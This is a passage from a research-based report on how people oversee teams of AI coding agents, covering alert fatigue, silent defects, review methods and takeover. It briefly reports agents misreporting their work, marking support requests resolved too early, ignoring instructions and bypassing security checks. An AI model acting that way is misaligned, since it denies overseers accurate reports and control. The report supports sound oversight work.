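Having a different agent write the summary would help if that agent checked sources the team hadn't used, but it could still overlook faults. *AgentGUI* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models found only a small fraction of the errors in raw records of agents' work. Models have improved a lot since then, so a firm should test its own summariser on records with known faults.

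Summaries are still useful, as the results for *DiLLS* suggest, but mainly for finding the right part of the record. Each sentence in a summary should link to the action or document it is based on. The summary should also list what the agents assumed, what they looked for and didn't find, and what they didn't check. If the lead's report had included the line "Currency unit: no source", the engineer would have had a reason to open the manual.

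### Why most alerts can be false

Even with a good display, the engineer won't be looking at it all the time, so the software also needs to interrupt her. Suppose a larger team sends 10,000 messages an hour, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but harmless messages are so common that most of the alerts will be false:

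share of alerts that are real = harmful messages caught ÷ (harmful messages caught + harmless messages flagged)

On average, the detector catches 9.5 harmful messages an hour and flags 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The engineer gets about 209 alerts, or one every 17 seconds, and fewer than 5% of them are real. If she spends 45 seconds on each, she needs more than two and a half hours to review one hour's alerts.

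The table keeps the share of harmful messages caught at 95% and changes only the share of harmless ones flagged:

| Harmless messages flagged | Alerts per hour | Share that are real | Time to review an hour's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 209 | 4.5% | 157 minutes |
| 0.5% | 59 | 16% | 45 minutes |
| 0.1% | 19 | 49% | 15 minutes |
| 0.025% | 12 | 79% | 9 minutes |

By comparison, a detector that caught every harmful message but flagged 2% of the harmless ones would add only one real alert every two hours. To move down the table, the firm would usually need a better detector, because setting the same one to flag fewer messages would also make it miss more harmful ones.

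A second check can also reduce false alerts. If it passed on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, the engineer would receive about 29 alerts an hour, 30% of them real, but the checks would miss about one more message an hour. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both are copies of the same model with the same information.

### How many alerts are too many?

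Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, since a single fault can set off alarms all over a plant. A standard guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), also known as EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Emerson, which makes control systems for such plants, lists typical targets:

| Measure | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator | Fewer than 12 an hour | More than 18 an hour |
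| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | More than 10 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | More than 15% |

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The engineer with 209 alerts an hour would get about 35 every ten minutes, so she would be in a flood all day. At the target rate of 12 an hour, she would see a high-priority alert about once every 100 minutes.

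Nobody appears to have tested these targets on people who oversee AI agents. An operator usually knows what a high-pressure alarm means, but an alert about an agent's message may need ten minutes of reading. At that rate, one hour's 12 alerts would take two hours to review, so the firm should treat 12 an hour as an upper limit.

Industrial alarms also have a stricter purpose than many software notifications. IChemE defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that standard, "helper 7 finished its task" should appear on the map of the job without interrupting anyone.

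### Why people stop responding

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for its causes in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders to do things like offer a vaccine or order a test.

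Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. If that pattern continued, a clinician who received three more per visit than a colleague would accept reminders only about a third as often. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were such repeats.

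The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over time, although it should have if people simply got used to them. But the evidence on this is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Anthropic's paid testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

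The clinic study compared clinicians with each other and did not change anyone's alerts, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Ignoring a reminder can also be the right decision, especially if it is a repeat. Even so, the results suggest that the shop should remove repeated alerts before trying louder or more colourful ones.

### Reducing the number of alerts

Plants often fall far short of the guidance. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting it may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their current number, and that firms struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of what is happening. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post for control engineers, lists several common techniques, including grouping, suppression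 and "shelving", which means silencing an alarm for a while.

Grouping combines alerts with a common cause. If five helpers rely on the note about cents and a detector flags all five of their files, the engineer should get one alert about the note, with the five files listed beneath it. The software can group them by tracing which files each helper read. Grouping by similar wording would be easier but less safe, because two alerts about "refund amount" could have different causes.

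One way to rank alerts is to multiply the chance that each is real by the harm if the overseer ignores it. An alert with a 5% chance of preventing a wrong refund of 4,000 euros is worth 200 euros on average, while one with a 90% chance of saving 20 euros of computing time is worth 18. She should therefore see the first one sooner, even though it is probably false. But an alert that will be useless in ten minutes may have to come before one about a refund that can't go out until tomorrow. The agents shouldn't set the priority of their own alerts, because they may make everything sound urgent.

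Suppression hides alerts caused by a fault she already knows about. Once she starts correcting the note, she doesn't need a new alert for every file that contains the wrong amount. A rule that silenced all refund alerts would be dangerous because it would also hide a second fault, such as paying the same customer twice. The rule should cover only refunds that are exactly a hundred times too large, show how many alerts it has hidden, and expire when she marks the note as corrected. Shelved alerts should also come back after a set time.

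Showing how likely an alert is to be real may help an operator divide their attention, but the evidence is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which alarms with several grades worked better than simple on-off alarms, and others by Bartlett and McCarley in which grades and percentages made no difference. They suggest that grades may have helped in the first experiments because people had another task to do and less time to check the alarms.

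In their own experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the system was "highly" confident in its advice (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). The labels brought no overall improvement. When the system was somewhat confident, students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots often dealt with low confidence by always rejecting the advice.

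An overseer might do the same with alerts. Suppose the detector splits its 209 alerts into 30 marked "likely", of which seven are real, and 179 marked "unlikely", of which two or three are real. She can review the likely ones in 22 minutes, but if she ignores the rest, she misses more than a quarter of the real alerts. When an "unlikely" alert concerns serious harm, the software could hold the action automatically, so that she doesn't have to read all 179 to prevent the harm.

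None of these techniques helps with a fault the detector doesn't recognise. A detector trained on threats, deletions and leaked passwords would probably have missed the note about cents. The list of shared facts that have no source might have exposed it, so the engineer needs a display she can explore as well as alerts.

### Who has to make oversight possible?

An overseer usually can't build such a display herself. Passi and Singh argue that companies treat the user as the safety mechanism but don't give her what she needs to do the job. Their requirements for effective oversight (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) largely match the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. A pause button is of little use to an overseer who can't tell when to press it, but builders of agents tend to concentrate on intervention because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to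 design a usable account of the agent's work.

The user may then take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to build in points where work slows down enough for someone to inspect it. They ask organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the work.

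Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It illustrates the problem well, but it doesn't measure how much their recommendations would improve oversight.

A good cue lets a person check an agent's work without reading its log. In one laboratory, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Before trusting the labels, the lead researcher glanced at a simple plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

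But he also knew of an error that might not show in the plot. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right. Similarly, the sample refund on the engineer's screen would expose a payment a hundred times too large, but she might not notice one a cent too small. Someone who knows payments well has to work out which errors matter and which cue would reveal each of them, and the firm has to give that person time for this before the agents start.

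## Reviewing the work that agents hand back

The shop's engineer sees most of her agents' work after they have finished it, when she has to decide whether to accept it. The hardest errors to catch at this point are silent defects, which are errors in finished work that passes the visible checks. For example, the refund code that paid out a hundred times too much had passed every test.

She can't read all of the work either. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents.

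### How developers judge finished work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent and then reviewed the result. Some had to start the review again after every correction, because an agent that fixes one thing may change others.

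To save time, developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed code and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when it used tools they didn't know. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers agreed.

Developers also trusted the agent's plan to show what it had done. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what the agent did in between. This is tempting because a plan is short and the developer has often worked hard on it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrate on the plan to have less to supervise later.

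A good plan can prevent misunderstandings, but it only describes what the agent intended to do. Suppose the shop's lead agent planned to confirm the currency unit in the provider's manual, but no helper did so. An engineer who reviewed only the plan would think someone had checked. She needs to compare the plan with the record, which would show whether any helper opened the manual.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review than a migration by a dozen agents.

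### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss silent defects. They asked each of 36 people to use a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' charges or merging overlapping class times. The agent delivered correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two.

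Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in a task, they had to pass automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functions. In tasks with a visible failure, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem, while in tasks with a silent defect all the checks passed.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

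More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A firm should therefore probably choose reviewers for how well they know the subject rather than how much they use agents.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that taking longer would help people catch more. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

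A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in class times. The difference between the two orderings remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, not conclusive.

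We can't use the 39% to predict how many defects the shop's engineer would catch. The experiment used one agent in a laboratory, and the researchers planted the defects in short programs. Participants had little at stake, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work. But two-thirds of their tasks contained an error, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

### Why generic checks fail

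In the billing task, the agent had to write a function that calculates what each member owes. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The version with the silent defect ignored refunds too. Here is how some tests with invented amounts would turn out:

| Test | Entries | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied test | Charges of 40 and 25 euros | 65 euros | 65 euros |
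| Test of cancellations | A charge of 40 euros and a cancelled charge of 15 | 40 euros | 40 euros |
| Test of refunds | A charge of 40 euros and a refund of 40 | 0 euros | 40 euros |

Only the refund test provides diagnostic evidence, meaning a result that would be different if the defect were present. Running the supplied test ten times would produce ten passes but none of this evidence. Asking the agent to check its own code may not help either if the agent has misunderstood what a refund is.

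A short calculation shows how much a pass should reassure a reviewer:

chance of a defect after a pass = chance before × share of defective work that passes ÷ share of all work that passes

Suppose 20% of the functions an agent writes have a defect, and a test never rejects a correct one. If every defective function passes, a function that passes still has a 20% chance of being defective. If half of them pass, that chance falls to about 11%, and it reaches zero only if the test rejects every defective function.

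Participants did some checking beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of the misses. In 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, and missed the defect. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, and the results exposed the defect in 35. But in five of the 35 they didn't realise what the results meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26, and in two other tasks they fixed it without testing anything specific to the task.

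After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the remaining tasks, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice or differences between the tasks may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence didn't become noticeably more accurate.

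To find a diagnostic test, the shop's engineer can go through the requirements one at a time and ask which input would give a different result if the agents had misunderstood it. To check the currency unit, she could send a 40-euro refund through the provider's test service. To check rounding, she could use an amount that isn't a whole number of cents, such as a third of 100 euros.

### The right result in the wrong way

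Even a thorough test of finished code doesn't show how the agents produced it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent broke a user's expectations of how it should do a task. They found 6,623 such failures, which they sorted into 23 types. In some of them, the agent still completed the task.

In 13% of the failures, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In 12%, it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and in 10% it misreported what it had done. One company judged a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking them as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed.

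These figures are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents depart from a plan. People are also more likely to post about unusual or annoying failures. But the reports show that developers who rely on an agent's plan are taking a risk.

Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate the types of failure. The types they considered most serious, such as bypassing a security control, tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and the study did not test whether they could notice the failures. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a new checkout page can look the same whether or not an agent switched off a security check while building it.

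The engineer therefore has to review the agents' actions as well as their code. She could look for helpers that changed files outside their task, used real customer data in a test or edited the tests themselves. Few developers seem to do this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

Software can help with part of the comparison. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that infers what a developer wanted from sources such as the conversation with the agent. The system separately describes what the code change does, then scores the mismatch between the two from 0 to 100. Developers who saw the score lowered it by about six points more from one version of a change to the next than developers who didn't. But those who saw it had chosen to use the new display,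 so they may already have been more careful.

### Giving one's own answer first

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may accept it without looking for other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. One remedy is to make her commit to her own answer before she sees the agent's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment with 199 people.

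Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think.

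| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so answering first may be no better than a short wait.

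Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the advice was wrong, they also tended to do worse with the systems they liked and trusted more. A firm therefore shouldn't choose a review procedure just by asking reviewers which one they prefer. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped other people.

Reviewers' dislike still matters, because they may find ways around a procedure that annoys them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. The shop could limit the procedure to a few important reviews, such as its three daily code releases. Before opening a release, the engineer would write down what a customer due 40 euros should receive and which unit the provider uses. If she didn't know the unit, she would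 have a reason to open the manual. No one in the experiment reviewed code, though, so the shop would have to test whether this works.

### Reviewing related changes together

If the engineer reviews tasks in the order they finish, she may read the note on cents in the morning and the refund code in the afternoon. She could compare them more easily if she reviewed the note, the refund code, its tests and the relevant manual page together.

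di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, had 28 developers review code changes, either as one large change or divided into coherent groups. Those who reviewed the groups reported fewer problems that weren't real. This saves time, but it isn't the same as catching more defects. Grouping also wouldn't have exposed the shop's mistake without the manual.

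### Testing the work independently

The evidence is stronger that new tests find defects the supplied ones miss. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined code fixes by AI agents that had passed every test in a widely used benchmark. An auditor wrote new tests to distinguish each fix from a known correct one, and these tests rejected 26.8% of the fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in the same benchmark and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed, or about 20%. In one case, the original tests tried only passwords stored as text, so they accepted 25 fixes that failed with passwords stored in other forms.

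Unlike these researchers, the shop has no correct solutions to compare with, so someone has to work out the right answers from the provider's manual and the bank's records. An agent could write the tests, but it should work from those sources and the requirements, without seeing the helpers' notes or code. Using another agent isn't enough by itself. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that an author and a reviewer may make the same mistakes if they rely on related models or information.

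The new tests may also be wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) argues that tests must accept correct work as well as reject defective work. A test that rejected everything would catch every defect but be useless.

Reading the tests may not be enough to tell whether they are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were similarly confident in both cases. Explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation.

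The engineer can learn more by running the tests on code she knows is right and on code she has deliberately broken. If she makes the code multiply every refund by a hundred and the tests still pass, they can't protect the shop from that mistake.

### Choosing what to review

Even with these aids, the engineer can't review everything closely. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the chance of an error shouldn't be the only basis for choosing. The possible harm, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer could do anything about the error matter too. The engineer can extend the method for ranking alerts, which multiplied chance by harm, to include all of these:

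value of a review = chance of an error × chance that the reviewer fixes it × harm prevented ÷ minutes needed

Suppose a new page layout has a 20% chance of an error that would cost 50 euros, and the engineer would have a 90% chance of fixing it in a five-minute review. That review would save an average of 1.80 euros a minute. If the refund code has a 2% chance of an error that would cost 50,000 euros, and she would have a 50% chance of fixing it in a one-hour review, that review would save an average of about 8.30 euros a minute. She should review the refund code first, even though it is ten times less likely to contain an error.

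The evidence for ranking work this way is still limited. In the paper's own test, this method did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, but that result depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers could act on.

Software that looks for risky code can also miss a lot. Meta's system picks out the parts of a code change that most need a person's attention. In a test on 208 changes with known problems, its top five choices included a right location for only about 10% of them. That was still three times the rate of Meta's previous AI reviewer.

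Meta also let some developers review and release low-risk changes themselves, without waiting for a colleague. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes. But developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so we can't tell whether the lighter review caused the difference.

### What a sample can show

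If the engineer chooses which work to review by risk alone, she will mostly find the kinds of error that someone expected. She also can't tell how common errors are overall, because the riskiest work isn't typical. She should therefore choose part of her sample at random.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose audits in which AI researchers have to explain their work to an auditor without help from AI. They calculated how many randomly chosen audits would be needed to find at least one failure. The same calculation works for reviewing agents' output:

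chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number reviewed)

| Failure rate | Reviews for a 50% chance | Reviews for a 90% chance | Reviews for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A modest sample can reveal a common problem but is much less useful for rare ones. If one item in 500 is defective, a random sample of 45 has only about a 9% chance of including a defective item. Even with a perfect reviewer, finding no defects in 45 items is good evidence only that the defect rate is below about 6%.

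The table also assumes that the engineer recognises every failure she sees. At a 5% failure rate, she would then need 45 reviews for a 90% chance of finding a failure. If she caught only four in ten failures, close to the rate in the silent-defect experiment, she would need 114 reviews.

Agents' errors often aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are. In the shop, the mistake about cents spread to five helpers' work. If it affected five of the 40 tasks, a random sample of five tasks would have about a 51% chance of including at least one of them. But the engineer would still need the manual to recognise the mistake and would then have to trace its effects outside the sample.

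Sampling also doesn't help a customer whose wrong refund wasn't in the sample. It best suits work that the shop can correct later, such as product descriptions. Refunds still need the automatic check against the bank's record.

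## Preparing people to take over

Suppose a customer reports a wrong refund at 10 pm, and the shop freezes all payouts. Someone then has to find out what the agents did, fix the code and decide by hand which customers get their money. The shop's engineer wrote payment code for years, but for the past six months she has mostly watched agents write it.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

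Long before AI agents existed, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automation in process plants and aircraft cockpits left operators less prepared to take over. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the machine. The operator loses the easy cases that used to provide practice but still has to handle the hard ones.

Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, when they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual but are probably neither. Bainbridge gives the example of changing a plant's output. An experienced operator makes the change smoothly in a few moves, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged the change. The shop's engineer could have the same trouble if she edited the refund code and a test failed, because the cause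 might be her edit or something a helper did an hour earlier.

Among other things, the engineer needs long-term knowledge of how payments work. People recall such knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge compares unused knowledge to a school subject someone once passed an exam in. She also argues that people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results, so a training course can't replace practice. The automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and she doubted that later operators would have the same skills. A shop that hired its next engineer straight into overseeing agents would have the same problem.

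The engineer also needs to know the current state of the work. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. They kept in mind mostly predictions and decisions about the plant, and few raw measurements. Someone who has to act suddenly has no such predictions or decisions to work from.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training. She argued this from scattered studies and did not test it directly.

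### What happens when the automation fails

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of it in 1995. People made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Some decided for themselves, some shared the decisions with the system, and some left them entirely to it. Then the system failed and everyone had to decide alone.

People who had depended on full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had also been less aware of the situation beforehand, noticing the basic facts about as well as the others but understanding less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this most likely happened because people had gone from working things out to passively receiving information. In the shop, an engineer who only reads "amounts are in cents" has no reason to ask where to find the currency unit, as she would have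 had to if she had chosen it herself.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a task, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a result always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. These are the averages:

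| Result | Correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation therefore tended to help during normal operation and hurt when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, but not how much worse people performed.

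The pattern was strongest in experiments that compared systems that only informed people with systems that also selected the action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in those experiments, but only two of them measured that performance. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a takeover would matter.

It isn't settled which part of a task, when automated, most affects people's ability to take over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task. People recovered less well from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions. Automating the choice between options lowered their workload and raised their situation awareness. The distinction may not matter much for an overseer, since agents usually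 both choose and act.

Automating less makes failures less harmful but also reduces the benefits of automation, according to slides for the US National Academies. An organization that wants the speed of an agent team has to accept some of this risk and prepare for it.

### Does this happen to experts?

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on fairly simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, while software did varying amounts of the work. With more automation, their situation awareness went up and they coped no worse when something failed.

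Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple systems can't safely be used to predict how people will perform in complex ones. If they are right, the shop could learn very little from laboratory results.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five criticisms of the simulator study. Most importantly, the automation never failed. A plant valve got stuck, but the software helping the crews kept working, and better software could well make a stuck valve easier to deal with. The awareness questionnaire asked which measurements were important, not what their current values were. Only eight crews took part, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It didn't measure routine performance, and the lumberjack effect is about how that compares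 with performance after a failure. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems when they had more automation.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and remained sceptical, warning designers that there is little evidence for the effect in complex work.

Which evidence applies to the shop depends on whether the agents caused the problem. If the payment provider's service went down while the agents worked properly, the engineer would be in a similar position to the nuclear crews with their stuck valve, and capable agents would probably help her. If the agents themselves had made the mistake, as with the note about cents, she would be closer to the people in the laboratory whose expert system failed. The crews also met a stuck valve in all four of their scenarios, so after the first one they had reason to expect trouble, which the engineer would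 not have.

Like the crews, she is an expert at complicated work, and there is little good evidence on how much performance experts lose. The shop should probably assume that she will be slower and less accurate when she takes over from failing agents, and run trials to find out by how much.

### Seconds for a driver, an hour for an engineer

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars that drive themselves but sometimes hand control back to the driver. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took about three seconds on average to take over.

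Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Drivers with more time generally took longer to take over but drove better afterwards, so a faster takeover isn't always better.

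The average is also a poor basis for planning. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some people may have taken much longer, and that collisions come from those unusual cases. The analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well, and the participants knew they were in an experiment.

An overseer of agents would probably need far longer to take over than a driver. When a driver looks up, she can see most of what she needs, such as the road and the other cars. But the state of an agent team depends on earlier events, such as which note a helper relied on and which files it changed as a result.

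Suppose a colleague, Ben, replaces the engineer at 4 pm. The agents have been exchanging 75 messages an hour since 8 am, each about 30 words long. The 600 messages so far would take him 72 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Meanwhile, new messages keep arriving, and they take nine minutes of every hour, or 15% of his time:

catch-up time = time to read the backlog ÷ (1 − share of time that new messages take)

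That comes to 85 minutes, and he would still have to understand what he had read. If the agents sent 500 messages an hour, reading the new ones would take all his time, so he would never catch up. A good display would shorten the reading a great deal, but plant operators took a quarter of an hour or more to work out what was happening in a plant they already knew.

In an emergency, the overseer should stop the team of agents before trying to understand what it is doing. Bainbridge proposed a similar rule for industrial plants. If stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. A person can respond if the process can run safely for the several minutes needed to diagnose the problem. If the process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. The plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the potential harm is unacceptable.

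### What a handover note must contain

At an ordinary change of shift, the engineer can spare Ben most of the reading by writing a note. Since operators rely mainly on predictions and past decisions, the note should contain these and not just a list of recent events:

| What the note contains | Example at 4 pm |
|---|---|
| The goal and what is finished | Change provider by Friday; checkout page done, refunds in progress |
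| Decisions and the reasons for them | Gift cards stay with the old provider, because the new one doesn't support them |
| Facts the agents rely on, with sources | "Amounts are in cents": no source |
| The next actions that nobody can undo | New refund code starts paying out at 11 pm |
| Known faults, silenced alerts and changed limits | Alerts about slow tests hidden until 6 pm |
| How to stop safely, and who can help | Hold payouts and send orders through the old provider; call the finance manager |
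| What the writer didn't check | The records helper's work since noon |

Without the last row, Ben would probably assume that the engineer had checked everything, but people may be tempted to leave it out because it makes them look careless. Software can fill in the payout times and changed limits from its own records, while the engineer has to write down the decisions and the gaps herself. The agents shouldn't supply the sources for the facts unless software confirms them.

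People can fill in a form without thinking about it. Bainbridge notes that some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. So before the engineer leaves, Ben should tell her what he expects to happen in the next few hours and look up at least one fact that has no source. If he opened the provider's manual at 4 pm, he would find the mistake about cents seven hours before the first payout.

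### When skill fades

A note can't make up for skill that a person has lost. The most direct recent evidence that AI can reduce skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots live on the screen.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, although allowing for chance, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

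The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload over the same period could explain it. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may still have had the skill but searched less carefully when no marks appeared. The study also doesn't show whether the effect lasts or whether practice would reverse it. Since it compared only unaided examinations, it doesn't show that patients did worse overall.

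These doctors still held the instrument and looked at every image. The shop's engineer does much less of the original work, so she might lose more of her skill. But she might also lose less, because knowledge of payment systems may last longer than the habit of spotting small details in a moving image.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and make the stronger claim that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight needs. An overseer has to know the subject, question what she reads and keep track of a long plan. When agents do the work, she looks for evidence and compares points of view less often, so these abilities weaken. People who are new to a subject may never develop them.

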